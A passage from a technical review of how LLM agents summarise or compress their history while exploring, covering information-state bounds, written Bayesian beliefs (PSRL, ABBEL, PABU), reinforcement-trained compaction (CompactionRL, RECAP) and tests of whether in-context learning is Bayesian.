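in expected reward over T steps, compared with the best policy that uses the full history. The factor ρ_t measures how sensitive the value of the remaining steps is to z. If the distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ρ_t is half the gap between the highest and lowest values in the compressed model.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every step has a reward error of ε = 0.01 and a prediction error of δ = 0.001. Over 100 steps, the reward errors add 2 to the bound and the prediction errors add at most about 5, out of a possible total reward of 100. Over 1,000 steps, the reward errors add 20 and the prediction errors add up to 500, out of a possible 1,000. Prediction errors matter more in long tasks because a wrong belief about the next z affects the value of everything that follows.

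Sinha and Mahajan also show that for endless tasks with a discount factor γ, the loss is at most 2/(1−γ) · (ε + γρδ). With the same errors and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 12, again out of 100.

Subramanian and colleagues' bounds compare the agent with one that has the full history and uses it optimally, whereas regret compares it with one that knows the best option. If the unknown payouts are part of the hidden state, the agent's Bayesian regret is at most the regret of the full-history agent plus the loss from compression. For this bound to stay at order √T, the reward errors must average no more than about 1/√T per step, and the prediction errors must also be small enough. If the error is the same positive amount at every step, the bound grows at least linearly in T.

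Subramanian and colleagues also use the two errors as a training objective for a recurrent network that compresses the history, and Sinha and Mahajan report that this clearly improved learning in the larger gridworlds. The theorem requires error bounds that hold for all histories, but training reduces the errors on histories the agent has encountered. Testing an LLM's summaries by comparing predictions from the summary with predictions from the full transcript would have the same limitation, because the transcripts would be only a sample.

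### Short windows of recent observations

A simple alternative is to keep only the last few observations and actions. Such a window is generally not an information state, and using it can lose a lot of reward. Sinha and Mahajan describe a line of cells in which one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The right action depends on the cell, but the agent sees only one of two colours, each shared by many cells. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that remembers its past actions earns a total discounted reward of 10, while the best fixed rule based on the current colour earns about 4. Adding a step counter would bring this back to 10, because the right sequence of actions in this task is always the same.

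A window can still be nearly as good as the full history in some POMDPs. *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces* (Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel, 2025) relates the loss from using a window to the stability of the filter, the procedure that updates the belief. A filter is stable if the influence of the starting belief fades as new observations come in, so that whatever happened before the window has little effect on the current belief. In the controlled version, this must hold while the agent's actions influence the state. Stability follows from observability, which roughly means that the observations reveal enough about the hidden state over time.

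The server example has this property. Suppose one agent starts with a probability of 0.99 that the server is healthy and another with 0.01, and both see the results pass, fail, pass, pass, pass, pass. Their beliefs end up close, at about 0.947 and 0.938, because the server may have failed or recovered since the start and the recent checks have supplied new information.

If an unknown payout probability never changes, however, old evidence about it stays relevant. After 700 successes in 1,000 pulls of A, the full posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.014. If seven of the last ten pulls succeeded, a posterior based only on those ten has a standard deviation of about 0.13. As the run continues, the full posterior keeps narrowing, but the ten-pull posterior does not. A longer window helps, but with any fixed window, some differences in payout probability are too small to detect reliably.

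The agent's choices make this worse. If the window contains only pulls of A, as in the earlier truncation example, two agents that disagreed about B before the window began will still disagree by the same amount. A good bandit algorithm rarely pulls the worse option late in a run, so the better the agent explores, the more often its window will contain only pulls of the better option.

Sinha and Mahajan mention a distinction from earlier work between an agent's situational state, which summarises its current situation, and its epistemic state, which summarises its knowledge of the environment. Their own results mostly concern the situational state. A coding agent's recent messages may well be enough to show which file it is editing and whether the last build passed, but they are a poor record of what it has learned about how often each of its tools fails.

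### Sufficient text for a language model

Nie and colleagues apply the idea of sufficiency to the text that an LLM reads. They define a "sufficient textualization" as a function φ that turns the history into text such that

(lowest regret using φ)/T − (lowest regret using the raw history)/T → 0 as T → ∞.

The lowest regret here means the lowest that any policy reading the given text can achieve. People who hold this view count the per-option summary of Krishnamurthy and colleagues as sufficient. They also count a format that gives each option's estimated reward and an exploration bonus of α·√(log t / N), where N is the number of times the option has been pulled. An agent that knows t and α can recover N from the bonus, so this format also preserves how much evidence there is for each option.

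The definition is much weaker than statistical sufficiency. Read literally, it refers to regret on a single task, where the policy that always picks the best option has zero regret regardless of its input. If the policy class includes that policy, even an empty text satisfies the definition. The definition is useful only if regret is measured across many tasks, for example as the worst case over all of them.

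Even then, the criterion compares only average regret in the limit. Suppose a text keeps the rewards from the first T^(2/3) steps and nothing afterwards. In a two-option bandit, the best policy can explore during those steps and then stay with the option that looks better, which gives a worst-case regret of order T^(2/3). With the full record, the rate is √T. Both rates go to zero when divided by T, so the shorter text counts as sufficient. But after a million steps, it holds the results of only 10,000, and regret is about 10,000 instead of 1,000, up to constant factors. A statistically sufficient summary would have preserved the √T rate and given the same posterior as the full record at every step.

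The definition also concerns the best policy that could read the text, and an LLM may not be that policy. The raw history is sufficient by definition, but in experiments by Nie and colleagues, models often did better when the prompt also contained the estimates and bonuses computed from that history.

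## Carry a written posterior forward

An agent that helps a customer with a broken internet connection has no obvious set of counts to keep. It can still write a note such as "probably the router (about 60 per cent), possibly the cable; the customer has restarted both", revise it after each answer, and use only the note to choose its next question. Supporters argue that language can describe almost any hypothesis and the agent's confidence in it, including hypotheses that nobody listed in advance. The note also stays much shorter than the conversation, and each update needs only the old note and the newest observation.

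### Posterior sampling with three model calls

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Dilip Arumugam and Thomas Griffiths build an agent based on posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), the form of Thompson sampling that keeps one hypothesis for a whole episode. Separately prompted LLMs sample the hypothesis, act on it and update the posterior.

One of their tasks is a combination lock with three distinct digits. The agent enters one digit at a time and learns whether that digit is in the right place, belongs elsewhere in the code, or is absent from it. Each episode is one attempt at the code:

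1. The sampling model reads the written posterior and produces one hypothesis that fits it. At the start, the text describes all 720 codes as equally likely, and the hypothesis might be 0-1-2.
2. The policy model reads the hypothesis and the current state and chooses the action that would be best if the hypothesis were true. Here it enters 0, then 1, then 2.
3. The updating model reads the old posterior and the record of the attempt, and writes a new posterior. If 0 belongs elsewhere and 1 and 2 are absent, 84 codes remain: those with 0 in second or third place and two of the digits 3 to 9.

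The agent starts its next attempt by sampling a hypothesis from the new text. None of the prompts includes an instruction to explore, so the agent explores only because the sampled hypotheses vary.

The designer writes the first posterior, and the wording affects what the agent records later. When the text gave each bandit option a Beta(1,1) prior, the updating model began to count successes and failures. On the lock, GPT-4o tended to list every remaining code. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word and gets similar feedback on each letter, there were too many candidates to list, so GPT-4o recorded the known letters and their possible positions.

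### Regret of the LLM version

Arumugam and Griffiths compared their agent with several others, including one that puts all past episodes in its input and one, Reflexion, that writes advice to itself after each episode and keeps all of it. With GPT-4o in every role, the posterior-sampling agent explored most effectively in both the lock task, which allowed eight attempts, and Wordle, which allowed six. A complete record is at most 24 or 30 steps, depending on the game, and fits easily in the context window. The advantage therefore came from better exploration, and the experiments do not test whether a written posterior can replace a history that is too long for the context window.

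The results depended on the sampling model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, in a bandit with five options where one succeeds with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. At a temperature of 1.2, the agent had lower regret over 100 steps than exact Thompson sampling, although this result comes from only 20 runs. At temperatures of 1 and below, the sampling model often produced a hypothesis in which the option with the most successes so far was the best, so the agent behaved much like a greedy one. Arumugam and Griffiths expect this behaviour to produce linear regret in longer runs. An agent can have the right counts in its text and still explore too little. Ordinary code could sample exactly from the Beta distributions in a bandit, but no such routine exists for a note about a customer's router.

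In a customer-service task, GPT-4o wrote the prior as a list of possible causes with probabilities, and sometimes left out the real cause. PSRL cannot add a missing hypothesis, though none of the other agents did significantly better. The PSRL agent far outperformed the others when the list was sure to include the real cause, but the researchers ensured this by giving GPT-4o the answer when it wrote the list, which nobody could do in real use.

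Random transitions were harder to handle. In RiverSwim, a standard exploration test, an agent earns 0.005 for swimming left at the left end of a river and 1 for reaching the right end. Swimming left always works, while swimming right succeeds 35 per cent of the time and pushes the agent back 5 per cent of the time. In a version with three positions and six steps per episode, regret grew almost linearly with GPT-4o. With o1-mini it grew sublinearly, about as slowly as with exact PSRL. The GPT-4o runs that the paper examines in detail also used lower temperatures, so the change of model may not explain all of the improvement. With four positions and 20 steps per episode, regret was linear again, even with o1-mini.

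The errors came from all three models:

- The updating model occasionally dropped a transition from the posterior, which stopped all progress if that transition was necessary for reaching the right end. Updating after every step instead of every episode made such losses less likely but required more calls.
- In the longer river, the sampled hypotheses kept giving noticeable probability to transitions that did not exist.
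- The policy model misread probabilities or settled for the small reward, even when its hypothesis was close to the truth.

An earlier version of the paper had only GPT-4o results and reported failure under random transitions. GPT-4o and o1-mini both date from 2024, and newer models may handle larger RiverSwim environments. But PSRL's regret bound assumes draws from the exact posterior, so it does not cover an agent that approximates the posterior in text, even if the agent's regret curve improves.

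### ABBEL and the belief bottleneck

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025), short for "Acting through Belief Bottlenecks Expressed in Language", tested written beliefs without a hand-written prior or random draws. At each step, the model makes one call to update the belief using the last action and the new observation, and a second call to choose an action from the updated belief and the task instructions. The belief is a bottleneck because no other part of the history reaches the second call.

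Lidayan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 on 40 tasks in each of six environments. Wordle and Mastermind require careful deduction. In Mastermind, the player guesses a four-digit code and learns only how many digits are in the right place and how many are misplaced. Twenty Questions and Guess My City require narrowing down a list of possibilities. Murder Mystery and Customer Service produce free-form text, and the agent has to pick out the relevant details.

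Gemini matched or exceeded its full-history success rate in most environments, with a small drop in Mastermind. The DeepSeek models generally lost more, especially in Murder Mystery and Customer Service, but not in Twenty Questions. After the first few steps, the beliefs were usually much shorter than the history, and in some environments they shrank as the agent ruled out possibilities. Gemini saved less space in Twenty Questions because it added a numbered fact to its belief after each answer, so the belief grew as steadily as the history. Where R1 did equally well with either input, it used 62 per cent fewer reasoning tokens to choose actions from its belief than from the full history.

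Some losses came from facts that the model did not record. If a customer answered "I'm not sure", the model sometimes left its belief unchanged and then repeated the question, since its input didn't show that it had already asked. The answer gave no information about the fault, but the agent needed to remember that the question had failed.

### Errors that become the next prior

Each update uses the old text as its prior, which gives the right result only if that text contains the full posterior. If the text is wrong, the next update starts from a wrong prior, and the evidence needed to correct it is no longer in the input.

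Lidayan and colleagues give an example from Mastermind with the secret code 4518. R1's belief included this code among the remaining possibilities. The model guessed 4517 and was told that three digits were in the right place and the other was absent. Three codes in its belief fit this feedback: 4518, 4527 and 4537. But during the update, R1 falsely recalled feedback on a guess it had never made, concluded that the last digit was 7, and wrote down only 4527 and 4537.

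Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the agent next guesses 4527, it will learn that only the 4 and the 5 are right, which contradicts both codes in its belief. It can then tell that something is wrong, but it no longer has the earlier guesses and feedback it would need to find the mistake. An agent with the full history could work out the list again. Models can sometimes correct a belief after contradictory feedback, as Lidayan and colleagues note, but they may not be able to make up for the wasted turns.

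Less extreme errors can be easier to recover from. If one faulty update makes the odds of the true hypothesis ten times too low, later evidence can outweigh the error, provided the agent keeps collecting evidence that bears on the hypothesis. Repeated errors in the same direction are worse because they compound. If every update overstates the odds in favour of an option by 10 per cent, then after 50 updates the odds are too high by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A model that rereads the full history may also misjudge it, but it doesn't have to start from its previous misjudgement.

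Even a low error rate matters over many updates. If each update has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly excluding the truth, and nothing corrects the mistake, the belief still includes the truth after 50 updates in only about 36 per cent of runs. Old errors can fade when the environment changes, as with the server in the earlier example, but errors about a secret code don't fade this way because the code stays the same.

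### What reinforcement learning repaired

Lidayan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write and use beliefs. In a combination-lock game, they rewarded it for solving the lock quickly and, separately, for each correct belief. To grade a belief, they had another LLM convert it into a list of possible digits for each position, then compared that list with the correct one, which a program computed from the full record. Before training, the belief-based agent did much worse than the full-history agent. After training with the grades, it did about 20 per cent better than a trained full-history agent. When trained without the grades, it solved nearly as many locks as the full-history agent.

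The grading method can miss an omission. After the attempt 0-1-2 in the earlier example, the correct lists allow 3 to 9 in the first position, and 0 or 3 to 9 in each of the others. Those lists permit 294 codes with distinct digits. The feedback has also shown that the code contains 0, which leaves only 84, but a belief that omitted this fact would still get full marks. The reward for solving the lock quickly still gives the model a reason to record it.

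In a question-answering task, the model trained on two questions at a time and was then tested on 16. Over three training runs, the belief-based agent answered an average of 3.44 questions correctly, against 3.63 for the full-history agent, a difference within the margin of error. The belief-based agent's longest input and output together came to about 1,040 tokens, compared with 9,600 for the full-history agent. Penalizing long beliefs reduced this to about 730 without lowering the score.

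The results were less favourable in a programming task where the agent asks a simulated user for missing requirements. After 100 training steps, the belief-based agent passed about 47 per cent of the hidden tests and the full-history agent about 53 per cent, though the former used half as much memory. No exact posterior was available for grading, so Lidayan and colleagues rewarded a new belief for making the latest observation easier to predict:

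grade = log p(latest observation | old belief, action, new belief).

These grades sped up learning but did not improve the result at 100 steps. The formula rewards the model for recording new information. It does not penalise losing older facts, because the old belief is also available for the prediction, so only the reward for the finished program penalises that loss.

### PABU: stored observations instead of a rewritten summary

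In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) object that methods for summarising or retrieving history assume the result is a sufficient state for choosing actions. LLMs learn to summarise from web text, and a summary that is good by that standard may not be what an agent needs in a particular environment.

Progress-Aware Belief Update saves selected observations instead of rewording the history at every step. At each step, a fine-tuned model decides whether to save the previous observation, identifies the current stage of the task, and chooses an action. The agent's belief consists of the user's request, the current stage, the actions already tried in that stage, the available actions and the saved observations. A fixed rule adds every action that fails to complete the stage, so the agent keeps a record of a failed attempt even if the attempt revealed nothing else. ABBEL's beliefs lacked this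 information when it repeated questions. The model may still fail to save an important observation.

On eight environments from the AgentGym benchmark, PABU completed 81.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 65.4 per cent for the best earlier method trained on the same task records, though it did worse than that method in two of them. Most of the improvement may come from the training rather than the belief. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, an ordinary full-history agent completed 48.5 per cent. Replacing unhelpful actions in its training data with ones that advanced the task raised this to 84.5 per cent, still with the full history. PABU's belief added another 5.5 points and halved the number of input tokens.

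The objection about sufficiency applies to PABU too. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a description of progress does not capture everything about the past that matters for the future, and that their belief is not a probabilistic estimate. The belief can record that the agent has tried an action, but it does not explicitly represent how likely the action is to work next time.

### Inspecting and correcting a written belief

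Supporters of written beliefs reply that people can read them and correct mistakes in them. Lidayan and colleagues did find the causes of several failures by reading what the models wrote. A reader can catch some errors by comparing the belief with the question, without seeing the history. For example, one question asked whether a building at 200 West Street was taller than another, but the model's belief gave the address as 110 West 7th Street.

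Omissions are harder to notice. Nothing in the belief "4527 or 4537" shows that 4518 is missing, so a reader would need the earlier guesses and feedback to find out. The lock's grading program used the full record for the same reason. An agent that deletes its history therefore also makes its beliefs harder to check.

There is less evidence that corrections during a task improve results. Lidayan and colleagues used the grades for training and did not test whether a person could repair a belief in the middle of a run. Models that had both their belief and the full history when choosing an action rarely did better than models with the history alone, and sometimes did substantially worse. R1 tended to ignore its belief and work out the situation again from the history.

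Another way to prevent update errors is to do the update outside the LLM. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) uses hand-written rules to maintain a belief about simple text games, and the LLM can consult that belief in natural language. The paper tests whether access to a belief improves decisions, and does not propose hand-written rules for larger problems. Whoever writes the rules must already know the relevant states and how they change, and that information is rarely available for a customer's broken connection.

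## Train the compression for reward and give up exactness

An exact posterior contains a lot of information that no decision will use. A coding agent that has fixed a failing test rarely needs the probabilities of the five explanations it considered, and an agent choosing between two nearly equal options loses little if it picks the worse one. Supporters of trained summaries conclude that an agent should learn by trial which facts to keep, and they judge a summary by the reward the agent earns with it.

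### Learning targets that need less information

Before LLM agents were common, researchers studied agents that deliberately limit what they learn. Suppose there are 10,000 options with payouts drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one pull reveals an option's payout exactly. Thompson sampling draws a random value for every untried option, and the highest of these thousands of draws is nearly always higher than the best payout found so far. So it tries a new option at almost every step and, over the first 1,000 steps, loses about 500 compared with always choosing the best option. An agent that settles for the first option paying at least 0.95 finds one after about 20 pulls and loses about 35 over the same 1,000 steps.

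Over a million steps, however, Thompson sampling loses less. It runs out of new options to try after losing about 5,000, while the agent that settled keeps losing 0.025 per step on average, or 25,000 in all.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent work out its own target. They use rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how few bits can describe something within a permitted error. Write E for the unknown environment, A* for the best action and r for an action's mean reward. The agent looks for a target action Ã that minimises

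I(E; Ã) + β · 𝔼[(r(A*) − r(Ã))²].

The first term, the mutual information, is the number of bits about the environment that the agent must acquire to identify the target. The second is the expected squared shortfall in reward, multiplied by a weight β that the designer sets. When β is very large, the target becomes the best action and the method becomes ordinary Thompson sampling. A small β favours a target that is easier to identify.

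In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) extend this to tasks with several steps, where the agent learns a simplified model of its environment. Their example combines N decision problems. Each action applies to all of them at once, and the nth problem gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. An agent that uses posterior sampling tries to learn all N. If N is 1,000, the first 100 problems account for about 69 per cent of the largest possible reward, so an agent could ignore the other 900 and still do fairly well. The regret bound includes a term 2KH√D for K episodes of H steps, where D is the permitted distortion. For any fixed D above zero, this term grows linearly with K.

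Both methods reduce what the agent has to learn but do not shorten its memory, because the agent recomputes its target from the posterior given the entire history. An LLM agent whose context window has filled up does not have that posterior. Reinforcement learning can search for a useful summary without that posterior.

### CompactionRL

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to carry out coding tasks and to summarise its own history. Compaction begins when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in a window of 64,000 or 80,000, depending on the model. The program appends a fixed instruction, and the model writes a summary of the user's requests, the files it changed, errors, decisions and pending work. The rebuilt context contains the system prompt (the standing instructions), this summary and the last two turns (each a response from the model and its result) word for word.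 The user's original request does not carry over separately, so the summary has to include it. Each run allows up to three compactions.

Each run ends with a single reward based on whether the task was solved, and this reward applies to every token the model wrote, in its summaries as well as its actions. Li and colleagues do not grade the summaries separately, because a hand-made measure might miss details that matter later. They train the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes tokens more likely if they led to a better outcome than a second network, the critic, had predicted.

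Compaction splits a run into segments, which required two changes to the algorithm. First, every token has the same weight, so a run with many segments does not count for more than a run with few. Second, a token gets less credit the more tokens there are in later segments. Without this correction, an early summary would get credit as if the task had ended right after it.

To measure how much summaries matter, Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the acting model and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. They used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent solved 49.0 per cent of the tasks with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5 per cent with its own and 55.5 per cent with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B. The two lower scores differ by only three tasks, but the agent solved 13 more tasks with the best summariser than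 with the worst. Since the agent compacted its history only about once per task, a single summary can determine whether it solves a task.

The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved after different kinds of training. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and every agent in the table used compaction during the test.

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench |
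|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, but no reward for summary tokens | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

On SWE-bench, most of the gain appears even without a reward for summary tokens, so the models mainly learned to work from compacted histories. On Terminal-Bench, nearly all of the gain depends on that reward. GLM-4.5-Air's summaries became longer and more detailed when their tokens were rewarded and shorter when they were not.

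Li and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with a 160,000-token window and no compaction. It solved 64.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, against 66.4 per cent for CompactionRL with an 80,000-token window. However, with three compactions, the CompactionRL agent could use up to 320,000 tokens in total, twice as many as the agent without compaction. This weakens the evidence that a trained summary is as good as the raw record. When limited to a single 160,000-token window, the CompactionRL agent scored 61.8 per cent.

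Another model, Claude Opus 5, graded the summaries from 0 to 5. CompactionRL averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for the model trained without compaction. The grade for recording earlier failures and rejected approaches rose only from 3.38 to 3.48, although an agent needs that evidence to avoid repeating its mistakes.

### RECAP and the credit for a single summary

The final reward is weak evidence about the quality of any one summary in a long run. Suppose an agent writes three summaries, and the second omits the command that reproduces a bug. The agent spends 20 steps finding the command again and then solves the task. A training method that rewards only success will reinforce the poor summary along with the two good ones. The same method will discourage a good summary if an unrelated mistake later makes the task fail. A critic can reduce this noise, but it has to learn from the same final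 rewards.

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) add a more direct signal in *RECAP*. After each compaction, they compare the model's probabilities for its next actions given the compacted context with its probabilities given the previous context. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

For example, suppose the model would run test A with probability 0.9 and test B with probability 0.1 if it could read the old context. With the summary, it gives each test a probability of 0.5. The divergence is

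0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

The summary's penalty is proportional to this divergence, summed over the actions before the next compaction. Each action also gets a correction, which is ln(0.9/0.5), or about +0.59, if the agent ran A and ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.61, if it ran B. Training adds the penalty and the correction to the task reward with a small weight and needs no extra runs.

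Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B with a 32,000-token window and up to three compactions. BrowseComp-Plus questions require many searches through a fixed collection of documents.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| Task reward and summary signal | 56.7 | 47.9 |
| Task reward and action signal | 60.3 | 47.1 |
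| RECAP (all three) | 62.8 | 51.1 |
| Task reward only, 128,000-token window, no compaction | 63.8 | 55.5 |

The summary signal alone did not reliably help, even though it addresses the credit problem most directly. The combination did better on both benchmarks, but the evidence is not strong. On BrowseComp-Plus, the standard deviation across four test runs was 3.9 points, nearly as large as the 4.6-point gain. On SWE-bench, Jiang and colleagues tried four weights, and two of them gave 46.3 and 46.5 per cent, slightly below the result for task reward alone. The reward-only baseline also had no critic, so these results do not show that RECAP would outperform CompactionRL.

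The comparison with the old context can miss lost information when an agent compacts more than once. At the second compaction, the old context already contains the first summary in place of the early history. If the first summary left out a fact, the second can omit it too and still match the model's earlier behaviour perfectly. Later divergences also provide no training signal for earlier summaries.

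A summary can also preserve a model's behaviour without preserving the evidence. If a model with the full record acts greedily and ignores how often it has tried each option, a summary can drop those counts without changing what the model does. RECAP would then give the summary the highest score, and a better decision rule could not recover the counts from it. The task reward might correct this, but only in tasks where the missing counts affect success.

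### A proposed regret bound for summaries

A contextual Markov decision process is a task in which outside information, such as the weather or a patient's medical history, affects the rewards and the results of actions. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Decide with Just Enough*, use an LLM to condense the history and this outside information into a summary C of at most 32, 64 or 128 tokens. The agent reads C together with the current state S. The objective is to maximise

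I(S; C) − λ·H(C),

subject to limits on tokens and response time. H(C) is the entropy of the summary, roughly the number of bits needed to describe it.

The mutual information in this formula is a poor measure of what a summary adds, because the agent already sees S. With a small λ, a summary that repeats S scores well. In a bandit the state never changes, so I(S; C) is zero for every summary and an empty summary scores best. The full training loss also contains the task reward and a penalty for summaries that change the agent's choices, and only these terms train the model to keep the record of payouts.

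Liu and colleagues propose a regret bound of

c₁·√(T·d) + c₂·√T·H(C)^(α/2),

where d measures the complexity of the policies and value functions that the agent can learn. The exponent α comes from their model of response time, β₀ + β₁·H(C)^α. They assume this relationship and then fit it to their measurements, which gives exponents between about 1.0 and 1.3.

The bound does not support the √T rate, which would be a strong result for compressed histories. It assumes that the best choices given the summary differ from the best choices given all the information by a KL divergence of at most ε, but ε does not appear in the bound. As with approximate information states, a fixed error at every step can make regret linear. The main text gives no proof that would resolve this conflict. The experimental figures also need caution because the paper reports a mean score of 24.9 on Atari Pong, a game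 that ends when one side reaches 21 points.

### Longer tasks and other goals

CompactionRL and RECAP report success rates on particular benchmarks, and neither has a regret bound. A success rate averages over tasks of limited length, so it does not show how losses grow as a task continues. There is some evidence that the training carries over to more frequent compaction. When Jiang and colleagues cut the window to 16,000 tokens, with a total budget of 128,000, RECAP still scored 60 to 63 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus. That window allows about twice as many segments as in training. But they did not make the tasks longer, and later summaries may lose facts in ways that a few compactions do not show.

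The horizon also affects which summary earns the most reward. Suppose A has succeeded in 12 of 20 pulls and B in 10 of 20. With ten steps left, the summary "choose A" loses almost nothing, because the agent has too little time to benefit from testing B further. Training on tasks of this length could therefore teach a model to drop the counts. But with uniform priors, B still has about a 27 per cent chance of being better. If the task continues for 10,000 steps and the agent always chooses A, its expected loss is about 240. An agent that kept the counts could avoid much of that loss by continuing to test B.

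A change of goal can cause the same problem. A coding agent trained to make tests pass gets no reward for recording a security flaw that the tests do not cover. If the user later asks whether the program is safe to release, an agent that did not record the flaw has to find it again. A sufficient statistic for the program's state would include the flaw whatever the reward, but nobody knows how to write a short one for a large codebase.

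A defender of trained summaries can reply that the exact guarantees never applied to deployed agents, because a general-purpose LLM that has compacted its history does not meet the theorems' assumptions. Designers who give up exactness therefore lose no guarantee that their agent had, and they get a measured improvement in its performance. Li and colleagues say that CompactionRL is already used in training GLM-5.2, a much larger model than those in their experiments.

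This reply is persuasive for open-ended work such as debugging, where the practical alternative is usually an untrained summary, but less so for a bandit problem, where the exact counts take up almost no space and the regret bound for Thompson sampling can still apply.

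## Does the model update as a Bayesian when everything fits?

If an agent with a compacted history explores too little, the compaction may have removed evidence, or the model may update incorrectly even when all the evidence is in the input. Testing the model on a short, complete history shows how much error remains when nothing has been lost. The regret bounds also depend on the result, because they assume posterior alignment, which means that the model's predictions equal the Bayesian posterior predictions for any dataset in its context.

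### Bayesian accounts of in-context learning

The Bayesian reading goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021), which models pretraining text as documents that each follow a hidden concept. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept that the examples in its prompt share. The paper proves that the model's predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows without limit, if the true concept is distinct enough from the others.

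A result about the limit says little about the first few hundred steps, in which a learning agent makes many of its mistakes. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, give a bound for finite data. They study regression tasks, where the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean. The error of any other predictor then splits into two parts:

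error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the posterior mean. The posterior variance is the uncertainty an exact Bayesian still has, and only more examples can reduce it. After three successes in four pulls, the posterior mean is 0.667 and the variance is 0.032. A model that predicts 0.75 has a Bayes gap of 0.007 and a total expected error of 0.039.

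For a transformer with m learned features, pretrained on N prompts of p examples each, the Bayes gap is at most of order

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of dimensions in an example and α measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction depends on the data. Because of the last term, longer prompts cannot make up for too few of them. In experiments on a mixture of linear and non-linear tasks, the error of a well-trained GPT-2-style transformer closely followed that of the exact Bayesian predictor.

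Several assumptions keep this result from covering an LLM agent. It assumes that inputs are drawn independently, but an agent chooses what to try next based on earlier results. It also assumes that the test tasks come from the same mixture as the pretraining tasks. Finally, the bound applies to a simplified transformer that averages the features of all examples with equal weight, which loses the number of examples. Such a model gives the same prediction after 3 successes in 4 trials as after 300 in 400, although Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives 0.67 and 0.75. The GPT-2-style model in the experiments does not have this restriction. Even a Bayes gap of zero would guarantee only the right mean, but Thompson sampling also needs the right spread.

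### The martingale test

Researchers can test a model for Bayesian behaviour without knowing its prior. With a uniform prior and three successes in four pulls of A, the probability that the next pull succeeds is 2/3. Now let the agent invent the next result by drawing it from this prediction. An invented success would raise the prediction to 5/7 and an invented failure would lower it to 4/7, so the average prediction afterwards is

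(2/3)·(5/7) + (1/3)·(4/7) = 2/3.

The invented pull contains no information about A, so on average it cannot change a Bayesian's prediction. A sequence of predictions with this property is called a martingale. If a Bayesian treats the order of the results as irrelevant, their predictions form a martingale, whatever the prior.

Falck, Wang and Holmes ran this test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) on Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In one experiment they gave each model 50 coin flips, had it generate more, and compared statistics of the generated flips with those from an exact Bayesian model. With 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the expected range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100, failures were more frequent. On draws from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 failed the main test, and GPT-3.5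 deviated from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

Long generated sequences are a harsh test because even a low error rate adds up over many steps, as it does when a model repeatedly updates a written belief. Falck and colleagues concentrate on short sequences for this reason. In an agent's loop, the rewards also come from the environment rather than the model, so errors in generated rewards do not build up. Failures on short sequences are therefore stronger evidence against posterior alignment than failures on long ones.

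The spread of the generated sequences also shows how uncertain the model is. For an exact Bayesian, this spread shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations. An agent that sampled from overconfident beliefs would tend to explore too little at the start of a task, when exploration is most useful.

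Theorists still assume that LLMs update as Bayesians. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses this assumption to derive guarantees for LLM agents in repeated games. It cites Falck and colleagues among the evidence for the assumption, although they concluded the opposite.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply more directly in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They trace the effect of example order to the positional encoding, which marks each token's place in a transformer's input. They also find that the models' predictions are closer to Bayesian predictions than to simple success rates, especially when there are few examples. As the title suggests, this defence concerns averages, whereas an agent reads its history in one order. The agent could shuffle the record and average the predictions over several calls,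 but each step would then require several times as much computation.

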